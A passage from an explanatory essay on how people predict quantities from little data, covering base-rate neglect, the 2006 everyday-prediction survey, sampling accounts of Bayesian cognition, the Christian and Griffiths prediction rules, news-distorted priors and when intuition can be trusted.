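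The choice of numbers also affects how serious base-rate neglect appears. In *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022) observed that researchers have often replicated the effect, but almost always with extreme values. In the rare-disease problem given to the Harvard doctors, the correct answer is 2%, but someone who ignores the base rate would say 95%. If 40% of the cabs in the cab problem had been Blue, the correct answer would have been 73%, and someone who ignored the base rate would have said 80%, an error of only seven percentage points.

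Experiments with more varied numbers find that people usually underweight base rates without ignoring them. In *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024), 12% of predictions agreed with Bayes' rule and only 5% ignored the base rate entirely. The average weight on the base rate was 0.45, where zero means ignoring it and one means using it fully. If the weight is an exponent on the prior odds, as is usual in such models, a person with a weight of 0.45 would answer about 65% in the taxicab problem, between the correct 41% and the usual answer of 80%.

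*On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) also found signs of base-rate neglect. People estimated the probability that a selected project was a success, then revised their estimates after an imperfect signal about it. The researchers compared cases with different proportions of successful projects. Under Bayes' rule, estimates should change most when success and failure start out about equally likely. If a signal is right 80% of the time, good news should raise an estimate of 50% by 30 points but an estimate of 90% by only seven. People changed their estimates by about the same number of percentage points whatever the actual proportion of successes.

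### What the 2006 results refute

Griffiths and Tenenbaum called their results "inconsistent with" heuristics insensitive to priors. Kahneman and Tversky had indeed claimed, without qualification, in the summary of their 1973 paper that intuitive predictions are insensitive to the prior probability of the outcome. Students' predictions followed different patterns for reigns and telephone waits, which is enough to show that the unqualified claim is false.

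It is harder to establish whether students gave their priors full weight. To apply the laboratory weight of 0.45 to the survey's questions, we can raise each prior to that power, which flattens it. The table compares the resulting predictions with the original ones, under the same assumption of uniform sampling.

| Case | Prior given full weight | Prior given a weight of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Film that has taken $40 million | $60 million | $98 million |
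| Man of 18 | 71 years | 67 years |
| Man of 60 | 76 years | 80 years |
| Man of 96 | 101 years | 105 years |

The lifespan question is the survey's most trustworthy in other respects, but it is a weak test of neglect. Neglect on the scale found in the laboratory would change each answer by only about four years, which is hard to detect with about 40 students per age. The film question is a far more sensitive test, and the students' median predictions were much closer to $60 million than to $98 million. This is evidence against neglect on that scale, provided that students knew how common blockbusters are. If they thought blockbusters were rarer than they are and gave that belief too little weight, the two errors could have cancelled out.

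Defenders of the heuristics view can reasonably reply that Kahneman and Tversky never found that people ignore priors when they have nothing else to go on. Knowing that a man is 18 rules out very few lifespans, so a student who predicts about 75 is mostly stating how long men usually live. The task resembles the question about Don, which people answered well in 1973.

Kahneman and Tversky had also predicted an exception that covers the survey. They thought people neglect priors mainly when each possible answer has its own stereotype, as engineers and lawyers do. They expected people to use the prior when the outcomes are points along a scale, as lifespans and film grosses are, and gave the example of judging whether a student is good enough to win a fellowship. Even people who judge by representativeness can give sensible answers to such questions, because the most representative lifespan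 for a young man is an ordinary one.

The survey's design may also have helped. Tversky and Kahneman noted that base rates have more influence when they vary among the problems one person sees. Each student in the 2006 survey answered questions about five different quantities in a row, which may have drawn attention to how the quantities differed.

This reply works best for small observed values. It is less convincing for a man of 96, because a typical lifespan is no longer a possible answer and the student has to combine his age with what she believes about lifespans. The heuristics account also doesn't predict what number she will give, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage complained that representativeness was still "a vague and ill-defined notion" more than twenty years after its introduction. The Bayesian model does predict a number. For a pharaoh who had ruled for 23 years, it used other students'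 beliefs about a typical reign to predict a total of about 35 years, which was close to the survey's answers.

The survey does not contradict the laboratory findings about how people use vivid but unreliable clues, because its questions included no such clues. Suppose the question about the man of 60 had added that his father lived to 97. A father's age at death is a weak guide to his son's, so the best prediction should rise only a little above 76. A student who answered 95 would be making the mistake that Kahneman and Tversky found with grades, even if she knew how long men usually live.

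## How a mind with limited memory could produce such predictions

Someone who hears that a film has taken $40 million so far may predict its final total from a few films she recalls or imagines that earned at least that much, rather than consider every total it might reach. Psychologists call theories of this kind *sampling accounts*, because each case that comes to mind acts as a sample from what the person believes. These accounts are meant to explain how people can approximate a Bayesian prediction without working with a whole distribution. Some also derive well-known errors from the same process.

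### Weighting remembered cases

Importance sampling, described earlier for lifespans, is one way to turn remembered cases into a prediction. Suppose a student recalls five films at random, with final totals of $3 million, $15 million, $50 million, $80 million and $200 million. To predict the total for the film that has taken $40 million, she discards the first two, which made less than that, and weights each of the others by one divided by its total. She then picks one of the three at random, with chances of about 53%, 33% and 13% set by the weights, and gives its total as her answer.

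Her memory supplies the prior, so she doesn't need to know how film grosses are distributed. If films that earn $50 million are twice as common as films that earn $80 million, they are twice as likely to come to mind. The weight supplies the likelihood, which is 1/*T* under the uniform sampling assumption. Her chance of giving a particular answer is therefore roughly proportional to the prior times the likelihood, as in Bayes' rule.

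The approximation improves as more cases are recalled. In the earlier example, half of all poems have ten lines, half have 40, and a friend quotes line 5, so the posterior probability that the poem has ten lines is 80%. The table shows how often a reader would answer "ten" if she recalled a few poems at random and chose one with probability proportional to its weight.

| Poems recalled | Chance of answering "ten" |
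|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 78% |
| Exact posterior | 80% |

A reader who recalls only one poem has no others to weigh it against, so her answers follow the prior. Five poems are enough to bring her answers close to the posterior.

Shi, Griffiths and Feldman (2010), in *Exemplar models as a mechanism for performing Bayesian inference*, connected this procedure to an established family of theories about memory. In an exemplar model, people store individual examples, and a new object activates the stored ones that resemble it. The paper proves that such a model performs importance sampling if the stored examples are a random sample of what the world contains and each becomes active in proportion to its likelihood. Psychologists had already proposed everything this mechanism needs for other reasons. The first condition is doubtful for films, though, because people hear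 far more about successful ones.

The paper also simulated the 2006 survey for the seven quantities with public records. The simulated people gave the weighted median of the cases they recalled instead of drawing one, so the student above would have answered $50 million. The table shows how far the median of 50 simulated people was from the Bayesian prediction and from real people's median. Each figure is the average distance over all the questions, as a percentage of the range of the Bayesian predictions for that quantity.

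| Cases each person recalled | Distance from Bayesian predictions | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 24% |
| 10 | 7% | 20% |
| 50 | 4% | 19% |
| Full Bayesian model | 0% | 18% |

Recalling five cases is enough to roughly approximate the Bayesian predictions. But the full Bayesian model matched real people's answers more closely than the simulated people who recalled five cases did, so the simulation gives no reason to think that people recall so few.

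Importance sampling works badly when the observation rules out most of what a person remembers. Under the bell curve used earlier, only about one man in ten lives past 96, so someone who recalls five lifespans has a 61% chance of recalling none that long. When that happened, the simulated people answered with the man's present age. Shi and colleagues also tried a version in which people keep recalling cases until they have enough that are still possible. It came slightly closer to the Bayesian predictions, but finding five men who lived past 96 would take more than 50 recollections on average.

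### When one case is enough

Mozer and colleagues proposed the model in which each person knows only two cases. They wrote that if people had needed about 20 samples each to match the data, they would not have considered this explanation different from the Bayesian one. Two samples seemed too few to count as Bayesian, and statisticians who use sampling in their calculations often draw hundreds or thousands. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) answered in *One and Done?* that a person needs far fewer samples to make a decent decision than to estimate a probability precisely.

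Their example is a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport. Suppose her experience implies a 70% chance that the bridge is faster. The best policy is always to take the bridge, which is right 70% of the time. If she instead imagines one possible state of the traffic and acts on it, she takes the bridge on 70% of trips and the tunnel on 30%. Her chance of being right is then

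0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

If she imagines three states of the traffic and follows the majority, she chooses the bridge 78% of the time and is right 61% of the time, only three percentage points more often than with one sample.

Whether those three points are worth having depends on how much time it takes to gain them. Suppose someone faces a long series of choices like this one, where each choice takes ten seconds to carry out and each imagined case adds one second.

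| Cases imagined per choice | Share of choices that are right | Choices per hour | Right choices per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random guess) | 50% | 360 | 180 |
| 1 | 58% | 327 | 190 |
| 3 | 61% | 277 | 170 |
| 5 | 63% | 240 | 152 |

Imagining one case before each choice is best here, because the time it would take to imagine more would be better used on the next choice. If imagining a case took as long as acting, it would be better to choose without imagining any.

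This result holds only if mistakes aren't penalised. If each wrong choice cancelled out a right one, five samples would do best, with a net score of 65 an hour against 52 for one sample. A probability of 70% is also close to the point where extra samples help most. They are useless at 50%, where nothing can improve on a guess, and almost useless near 100%, where the first sample is almost always right. When all probabilities are equally likely beforehand, one sample raises accuracy from 50% to 67%, three raise it to 70%, and perfect knowledge of the probabilities would raise it only to 75%. Averaging over all these probabilities, Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best even when mistakes are penalised, if acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. They thought a ratio near ten was realistic for laboratory tasks but called this speculation.

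An estimate of a quantity can be nearly right, unlike a choice between two routes. Vul and colleagues compared estimating to throwing a ball of paper into a bin. Careful aim helps only from across the room. It is unnecessary when the bin is just below the hand and useless from the top of the Empire State Building. Similarly, taking many samples is worthwhile only when each one takes little effort and the range of acceptable answers is neither much wider nor much narrower than the person's uncertainty.

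For film grosses, relying on a single draw adds quite a lot of error. Under the fitted power law, someone who always predicts the median of $60 million for the film that has taken $40 million will miss by about $48 million on average, while someone who answers with one random draw from the posterior will miss by about $80 million. When the posterior is bell-shaped, using one draw instead of the median increases the average miss by 41%, and using the average of five draws increases it by only 10%.

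Some of the evidence that people answer from a few samples comes from research on categorisation. In one experiment, more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven test objects. The share of people who put each object in a category closely matched the Bayesian probability. But each person seemed to apply only one or a few of the possible rules to all seven objects. The group's answers reflected every plausible rule because different people had picked different ones.

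Vul and colleagues saw the same pattern in the 2006 survey. The spread of students' answers closely matched the Bayesian posterior overall, although the predictions for lifespans were less spread out. This is consistent with each student answering with a draw from the posterior, but also with students holding different beliefs.

If people use few samples to save time, they should use more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this with 25 earlier experiments in which people repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would occur. People in such experiments often *probability match*, choosing an outcome that occurs 70% of the time on about 70% of trials, which is what one sample per guess would produce. Vul and colleagues estimated how many samples would account for the choices in each experiment and found that the number rose with the money at stake (a correlation of 0.61). However,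 the experiments differed in many other ways. The estimated number of samples and the amount at stake also both depend partly on how predictable the outcome was, so some of the correlation may come from the way they were calculated.

A few samples can also miss a rare disaster. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, where someone who imagines a single outcome has a five in six chance of imagining that the gun does not fire. They suggest that the mind might sample extreme outcomes more often than they are likely to occur. The availability heuristic would then be a side effect of this sensible precaution. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops this explanation mathematically.

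### Asking the same person twice

If a person's guess is a random draw from her beliefs, a second guess should contain some new information. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in 2008 by twice asking people the same questions about obscure facts. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the benefit was larger when more time had passed between them. Other researchers repeated the experiment in 2014 after registering their plans. A McGraw Hill statistics exercise based on their study confirms the benefit of averaging, but the study did not find that delay increased it.

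A much larger test came from a Dutch casino chain. For seven weeks in each of three years, visitors could guess how many small objects filled a container shaped like a champagne glass, and the closest guesses shared a prize of €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed all 1.2 million guesses. About 60,000 players a year guessed more than once. In 2013, the mean squared error was 3.12 for their first guesses, 2.73 for their second and 2.47 for the average of the two, on a logarithmic scale that treats half and double the true number as equally wrong.

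The gain was much smaller than the gain from asking someone else. Averaging ten guesses by one player was about as good as averaging the guesses of 1.6 to 2 different players. Even averaging an unlimited number of guesses by one player would have been at most about as good as averaging the guesses of two people.

Van Dolder and van den Assem explain this by dividing each error into three parts. One is a bias that all players share, such as a general tendency to guess too low. Another is a personal bias, which is the same each time a given player guesses and has a variance of *τ*² across players. The rest is random noise with a variance of *σ*², which changes from guess to guess. Averaging many guesses by one player removes the noise but leaves *τ*². Averaging the guesses of *n* players reduces both to (*τ*² + *σ*²)/*n*. The two methods are equally accurate when

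*n* = 1 + *σ*²/*τ*²

Players may also have learned between guesses, so the researchers shuffled each player's guesses to remove that effect. The value of *n* then fell to about 1.5, which means that the variance of personal bias was about twice that of the noise.

This counts against the simplest sampling account. If all players drew fresh guesses from one shared distribution, there would be no personal bias, and a player's own second guess would help as much as a stranger's. Vul and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they repeatedly asked people to estimate the prices of goods such as diamond rings. One person's guesses varied much less than the real prices, while different people's guesses varied nearly as much. Vul and colleagues thought this was mainly because people remember their earlier samples and reuse them. They based this partly on the finding that people with poorer working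 memory give less similar guesses.

The casino data support part of this explanation. Two guesses by the same player had a correlation of about 0.8 when made at the same moment and about 0.5 when made several weeks apart. Averaging the two reduced the squared error by 16% to 18% for simultaneous guesses and by about 30% for guesses more than five weeks apart. The players chose when to guess again, so something other than the delay may have contributed. Even if a player could wait long enough for the temporary similarity between guesses to fade, averaging unlimited guesses from that player would still reduce error slightly less than averaging one guess from each of two people. The remaining bias must come from lasting differences between players.

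Personal bias may matter less in predictions about lifespans or films than in judgements of what a glass contains, because the latter depend on eyesight and geometry. Still, people can sample from their beliefs and also differ from one another in what they believe. The iterated-learning results of Lewandowsky and colleagues are compatible with both.

### Biases from stopping early and from small samples

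In importance sampling, each remembered case is independent of the others. Another common statistical method starts from one value and moves by small random steps, eventually visiting each value in proportion to its posterior probability. The early values are still close to the starting point, so statisticians usually discard them. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, argued that a person with limited time may do best to stop during this early phase. Her answer will then be too close to her starting value, an error that Tversky and Kahneman called anchoring.

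An invented example shows why stopping early can be sensible. A student wants to estimate the typical reign of a pharaoh and starts from a modern monarch who reigned for 50 years. Her knowledge of ancient Egypt would eventually lead her to 20 years, and each step of thought closes a fifth of the remaining gap on average. The first step brings her six years closer, to 44, but the sixth would bring her less than two years closer. If a step is worth the effort to her only when it improves her estimate by at least two years, she will stop after five steps and answer about 30. If accuracy matters twice as much to her, an improvement of one year is enough, so she will take nine steps and answer about 24.

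The account therefore predicts that people will adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher, and more when the penalty for errors is higher. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed both predictions in two experiments, whether people had produced the starting value themselves or the researchers had given it to them. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* reports that one model of this kind explains ten known findings about anchoring. The experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers varied the penalties themselves. A theorist who can choose the penalty for each step of adjustment after seeing people's answers could explain almost any amount of anchoring.

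Stopping early may not fully explain how a comparison value affects people's estimates. Researchers at the University of Warwick reported in 2022 that judgements show repulsion as well as anchoring, with some estimates moving away from the comparison value. A process that stops too close to its starting point would not produce repulsion.

Sampling can also distort judgements of probability. Someone asked for the chance of rain might call to mind three similar days and find that it rained on all of them. Taken literally, this sample gives a probability of 100%, which is far too confident. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, proposed that people correct for this with a generic prior, a mild assumption about probabilities that they apply to any question. If the prior treats all probabilities as equally likely, the best estimate after *s* successes in *N* samples is

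(*s* + 1)/(*N* + 2)

With the correction, three rainy days out of three give an estimate of 80%. The correction makes estimates from small samples more accurate on average, but it also pulls them towards 50%.

This pull could explain the conservatism that Edwards found. In the example of the two bags of chips, the evidence implies a 97% chance that the chosen bag is the mostly red one. A person who imagines five cases drawn from that posterior and applies the formula will answer about 84% on average. She combines the prior and the evidence correctly and errs only when she turns her samples into a number.

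The same correction makes a person's probability judgements inconsistent with one another. The film that has taken $40 million has a 50% chance of passing $60 million in total, made up of a 25% chance of finishing between $60 million and $90 million and a 25% chance of finishing higher. If a person judges each of these three probabilities separately, using five samples each time, her average answers will be 50% for passing $60 million and 32% for each of the two parts, which add up to 64% instead of 50%.

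A rival to the Bayesian sampler, probability theory plus noise, predicts the same average answers for simple events and for combinations of events. It assumes that people read frequencies from memory and sometimes misread them. The models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain given that it is cold. In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that the Bayesian sampler better predicted people's average judgements of these. Which model better matched the spread of each person's answers depended on how many samples the researchers assumed people take.

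*How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* proposes a way to estimate how many cases people draw on from how much their repeated judgements vary. If an event has a true probability of 50% and someone judges it by counting five cases, their answers will have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. With 50 cases, it falls to about seven. The method needs repeated judgements that don't simply copy earlier ones, and the casino guesses suggest these are hard to get. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) allow for this dependence by assuming that each sample resembles the one before. They apply the model to probability judgements, other estimates, choices and response times.

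### Whether a random answer can be rational

The philosophers Eberhardt and Danks, in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*, object that someone who draws an answer at random from her posterior is not reasoning optimally. Suppose the evidence gives three hypotheses probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. Any rational person with these beliefs who wants to be right should choose the third. Yet researchers often count a Bayesian model as successful if 30% of people choose the first, 30% the second and 40% the third. People who answer this way are right only 34% of the time, when they could be right 40% of the time by always choosing the third.

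One example from Eberhardt and Danks is an experiment in which young children heard a story about a deer that kept getting itchy spots, and then said what had caused them. The experimenters compared the share of children who chose each cause with the probability that a single ideal child would assign to it. Eberhardt and Danks argue that four claims behind such studies cannot all be true: people are Bayesian, they choose the best option given their beliefs, the experiment gives everyone the same beliefs and aims, and the spread of answers matches one person's posterior.

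They considered several explanations. Random choice can be sensible for animals that compete for food, because those that all go to the richest spot have to share it. But one person's knowing the right answer doesn't stop others from knowing it too. Participants might instead hold slightly different beliefs and each choose the best answer given their own. The group's answers would then vary, but they would match the posterior exactly only if the beliefs differed in a particular way. This explanation is more plausible for the 2006 survey than for most of the studies they discuss, because the students in the survey brought their own beliefs about films and lifespans.

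Eberhardt and Danks also found it strange that people should manage the difficult step of updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule but fail at the easy step of picking the most probable answer. Sampling accounts explain this well. On these accounts, a person has only the cases that come to mind, not a list of probabilities, so to find the most probable answer she would have to generate many more cases and count how often each answer came up.

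The reply based on limited resources is that a habit of giving quick, imperfect answers can bring more reward over time than a habit of giving careful ones. On this view, "optimal" describes the habit rather than each answer. The driver who imagines only one state of the traffic makes a worse choice than she could have made on that trip, but her habit may be the best one for someone with many choices to make.

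Whether this reply covers everyday prediction depends on how much the time saved is worth to people, which nobody measured in the 2006 survey. The students answered only five questions each and could easily have spent a few more seconds on the film question. Defenders can say that the students brought a habit from daily life, where time matters more. Eberhardt and Danks had anticipated this kind of defence, and replied that its defenders must specify which everyday task the habit suits and why people apply it to a different one. Experiments that vary the reward for accuracy could help settle the matter. If students answer from one or two samples to save time, each student's repeated predictions for the same film should move closer to the posterior median when the reward is larger.

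## What the findings imply for predicting from little data

Griffiths and the writer Brian Christian turned the three prediction functions into advice in *Algorithms to Live By* (2016), a popular book on applying computer science to ordinary life. Their Multiplicative Rule, for quantities that follow a power law, is to multiply the amount so far by a constant. Their Average Rule, for bell curves, is to predict something near the average. Their Additive Rule, for Erlang distributions, is to add a constant to the amount so far. Using a rule requires knowing which one suits the quantity and what constant or average to use.

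### An example of each rule

Suppose an online petition has 2,000 signatures. People share popular petitions more than unpopular ones, so most collect a few names and a handful collect millions. If past petitions follow a power law with *γ* = 2, the multiple is about 1.41, and the forecast is a final total of about 2,800 signatures. For a petition with 50,000, the forecast is about 71,000. Like the 2006 model, these forecasts assume the reader comes across the petition at a random point in its progress. Someone who gets an e-mail about every petition that reaches 2,000 should forecast double that number, 4,000, for the reason Caves gave.

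The Average Rule suits pregnancies. If they last 40 weeks on average, with a standard deviation of ten days, the best guess for a woman who is 20 weeks pregnant is a total of 40 weeks. For a woman at 41 weeks, who has already passed the average, the best guess is about five more days.

The glasses in a café break by accident, long before they wear out. If an accident is equally likely on any day and glasses last a year on average, half of those in use today will break within about eight months, however old they are. The predicted total lifespan is therefore ten months for a two-month-old glass and three years and eight months for a three-year-old one.

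The wrong rule can give absurd answers. If we multiplied by 1.41, as for the petition, we would predict that the woman at 20 weeks will give birth at 28 weeks, and that a woman at 40 weeks has more than 16 weeks to go.

Christian and Griffiths call quantities like the life of a glass "memoryless" and say the Erlang distribution has this property. Strictly, it belongs to the exponential distribution, which describes how long the glasses last. With an Erlang prior, the amount to add to the observed value is constant only under the uniform sampling assumption.

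### Choosing a rule

Few people can name the distribution a quantity follows, but they often know what makes it stop growing. They can then ask how the chance that it will stop soon changes as it grows.

| Chance of ending soon | Typical reason | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Success attracts more success, or weak cases drop out early | Multiply |
| Rises | Something wears out, or there is a natural length | Stay near the average, then add a little |
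| Stays the same | Accidents can happen at any time | Add a constant |

Christian and Griffiths give websites, cities and firms as examples of the first row, because the largest ones attract the most new links, residents and clients. They also connect each rule with how surprising an ending would be at different times. The collapse of a very old company is more shocking than that of a new one, which suggests multiplying. A death at 30 is more surprising than one at 90, which suggests staying near the average. An ending that would be equally surprising at any time suggests adding a constant.

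Some quantities fit more than one row. Weak restaurants tend to close early, so a restaurant's prospects improve with age at first, but a family restaurant may also close when its owner retires. A forecaster could predict the family restaurant's lifespan by multiplying its present age, then cap the prediction at the owner's likely retirement.

### Predicting without direct experience

Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that people who have no experience of a quantity borrow a distribution from something more familiar. The students' predictions for pharaohs' reigns show how this can partly succeed, because they had the right shape but the wrong scale. Death and succession end the reigns of both pharaohs and modern monarchs, so the two distributions have a similar shape but different typical lengths.

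It therefore makes sense to work out the shape of the distribution by thinking about the process, and to look up its scale. If the scale can't be looked up, trying two values shows how much the prediction depends on it. Someone unsure whether a typical reign lasted 10 or 30 years would predict that a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years will reign for about 15 or 23 in total.

The effect of a wrong scale depends on the rule. As the case goes on, the error stays the same with the Additive Rule, shrinks with the Average Rule and grows with the Multiplicative Rule. With the Average Rule, a person who thinks that men live to 85 on average, when the true figure is 75, will guess about ten years too high for a man of 18 but less than two years too high for a man of 96. For the Multiplicative Rule, *Probability rules for how much longer something will last*, a reader's note on the book, gives a multiple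 of about 1.4 for films, whereas the 2006 paper gives 1.5. Their forecasts therefore differ by $9 million for a film that has taken $90 million and by $90 million for one that has taken $900 million.

If no comparison suggests even a rough scale, doubling the amount so far is a reasonable last resort.

### How remembered priors become distorted

Christian and Griffiths warn that people talk mostly about unusual things, so what they hear is a poor guide to what is common. They cite the sociologist Barry Glassner, who noted that the murder rate in the United States fell by 20% during the 1990s while coverage of gun violence on American news increased by 600%. Their advice is to "protect your priors", which might mean turning off the news.

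News coverage of causes of death is unrepresentative. *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Our World in Data, 2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States with their coverage by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News in 2023. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of these deaths but only 7% of the coverage. Homicide's share of coverage in the *New York Times* was 43 times its share of deaths.

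It is less clear that this coverage distorts people's beliefs about how common each cause is. In the classic study, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon which of two causes killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. The researchers concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate undramatic ones, and suggested news coverage as one reason.

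Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original American data together with data from two later studies in Germany and Switzerland. Media coverage favoured dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's estimates did so only in the American data. The combined data were five to seven times more probable if people's errors were unrelated to how dramatic a cause of death was than if they were related. People's estimates were much more closely related to the number of deaths they could recall among people they knew than to media coverage. Pachur concluded that people may discount examples they know only from the media.

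His analysis used group averages and compared only people's rankings of the causes, so it could have missed smaller distortions. News may also affect people's worry more than their estimates of frequency. In a survey cited by Our World in Data, 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely did, though worried people may also seek out more crime news. The evidence that turning off the news improves predictions is therefore weaker than it appears from the coverage figures.

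Personal acquaintances can also be a misleading sample. In *Why Wealthier People Think People Are Wealthier, and Why It Matters*, Dawtry, Sutton and Sibley (2015) found that wealthier Americans reported wealthier social circles and gave higher estimates of average wealth in the country. Rich people tend to live near other rich people, which biases their sample. Causes of death are probably less clustered, which may be why acquaintances were a fairly good guide to them in the studies Pachur analysed.

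A prior can also become out of date. An Our World in Data article notes that death rates from cancer and heart disease have fallen a lot in recent decades, so someone who learned about these illnesses from relatives who died in the 1980s may be too pessimistic about a patient today. The same article reports that in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, although crime fell greatly over the period. Old memories alone can't explain this, because people who hadn't noticed the fall would have said that crime was unchanged. But the surveys show that a belief about a trend can remain wrong for decades.

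Written records go out of date too. Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected their box-office figures in 2003, so anyone multiplying a film's takings so far by 1.5 to predict its total would need to check that the figure still holds.

### From accurate guesses to justified ones

The 2006 survey found a match only between group medians and a model's predictions, which does not justify each person in trusting her own guesses. Even an individual whose guess is accurate may have been lucky. For example, a student who predicts that a man of 60 will live to 76 because 76 is her house number has given the same answer as the model without a good reason for it.

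Reliabilists in philosophy hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs. On this view, a student can be justified in her guess about the man of 60 without being able to explain it, as long as her way of guessing is reliable. A standard objection, called the generality problem, is that any belief results from both broad and narrow processes, so it is unclear which one has to be reliable. Students do well at guessing how long men live, but they do worse at the broader process of guessing how long something will last by thinking of similar cases, which includes their guesses about pharaohs' reigns.

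Internalists, by contrast, require the person to have access to her reasons. The student would need a reason to think the lives she remembers are typical, such as having heard about many deaths and having no reason to think those people unusual. The survey didn't ask students for reasons, so it can't show whether they met this standard.

A person's probabilities are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability, which here includes revising them by Bayes' rule. They are *calibrated* if they match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the events the person considers 70% likely occur. People can be coherent without being calibrated. Robbie Sutton, one of the researchers who studied beliefs about wealth, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Having Wealthy Neighbors May Skew Beliefs About Overall Wealth Distribution* that rich and poor people may reach very different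 conclusions even if they "follow rules of statistical inference". The reverse happens in the taxicab problem, where people know exactly how common Blue cabs are but combine that figure badly with the witness's evidence.

The 2006 survey mainly tests calibration, because its priors came from public records. It is a weak test of coherence, since each student made only one prediction about each quantity and so could not contradict herself. The predictions about pharaohs' reigns are some evidence of coherence because they fitted students' mistaken belief about typical reigns, but the belief and the predictions came from different people. The later experiments with several observations test coherence more directly.

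A well-calibrated prior matters most when data are scarce, because the prior then has the most influence on the prediction. Someone predicting from a single figure can reason correctly and still be badly wrong if their prior is poorly calibrated.

### When to trust a guess

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies experts at work, has spent much of his career defending professional intuition. He and his colleagues found that experienced fire commanders usually considered only one plan, imagined how it would play out, and changed it if they saw a problem. Other researchers studied nurses who could tell that a premature baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how they knew, but by interviewing them the researchers identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

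Christian and Griffiths offer a different argument for trusting first impressions. Someone who keeps thinking will consider more factors, and when data are scarce or unreliable, the later ones may reflect only chance patterns. Statisticians call relying on such patterns overfitting. If the most important factors come to mind first, further thought can make the prediction worse.

The case against intuition goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between expert forecasts and simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every one. A later review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, found that formulas did better in 63 and experts in eight, with no clear difference in the other 65.

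Part of the formulas' advantage is consistency. Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a formula for each clinician that imitated that clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they treated similar patients in the same way every time. Everyday predictions can benefit too, because someone who writes down a multiple of 1.5 for films will not use 1.3 one day and 2 the next.

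In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) looked for their disagreements and found few. They agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable clues and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct, because a mistaken intuition can feel just like a correct one.

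By this standard, people should be better at predicting film run times and baking times than film grosses, because they see films end and cakes come out of the oven but seldom learn what a film finally earned. The 2006 results fit this only loosely. The answers about pharaohs were the least accurate, as expected, but students did well on terms in the House of Representatives, which few of them can have followed closely. Kahneman and Klein wrote mainly about people who recognise subtle signs in a particular case, and getting a rough sense of how long something usually lasts may take much less practice.

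The survey can't show that intuition is better than a calculation. Griffiths and Tenenbaum scored students by how close they came to predictions calculated from the records, so the students could at best match the calculation. To find out whether people can do better, researchers would have to compare both sets of predictions with how long particular men lived or how much particular films earned. People might do better when they know something relevant that the records leave out, such as that a man is seriously ill. But the experiments on grades and personality sketches suggest that they would often give such details too much weight.

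For a casual question about a familiar quantity, an intuitive guess is usually good enough, and looking up the records may not be worth the trouble. A table or formula is better when the stakes are high, the quantity is unfamiliar, or the same kind of prediction comes up repeatedly. It is also better for predicting how long one's own projects will take, because people tend to rely more on their plans than on their past delays. Kahneman and Klein add that a formula requires a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of the outcome and conditions unlikely to change. They give the example of personal loans, where formulas have largely replaced loan officers' judgement and made decisions faster, cheaper and fairer.

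The survey's lifespan question asked students to imagine assessing an insurance case. A guess two years too high is still reasonable for one man, but an insurer whose staff guessed two years too high on average would repeat that error across thousands of policies, and it would not cancel out. The insurer should use a life table and update it as death rates change.
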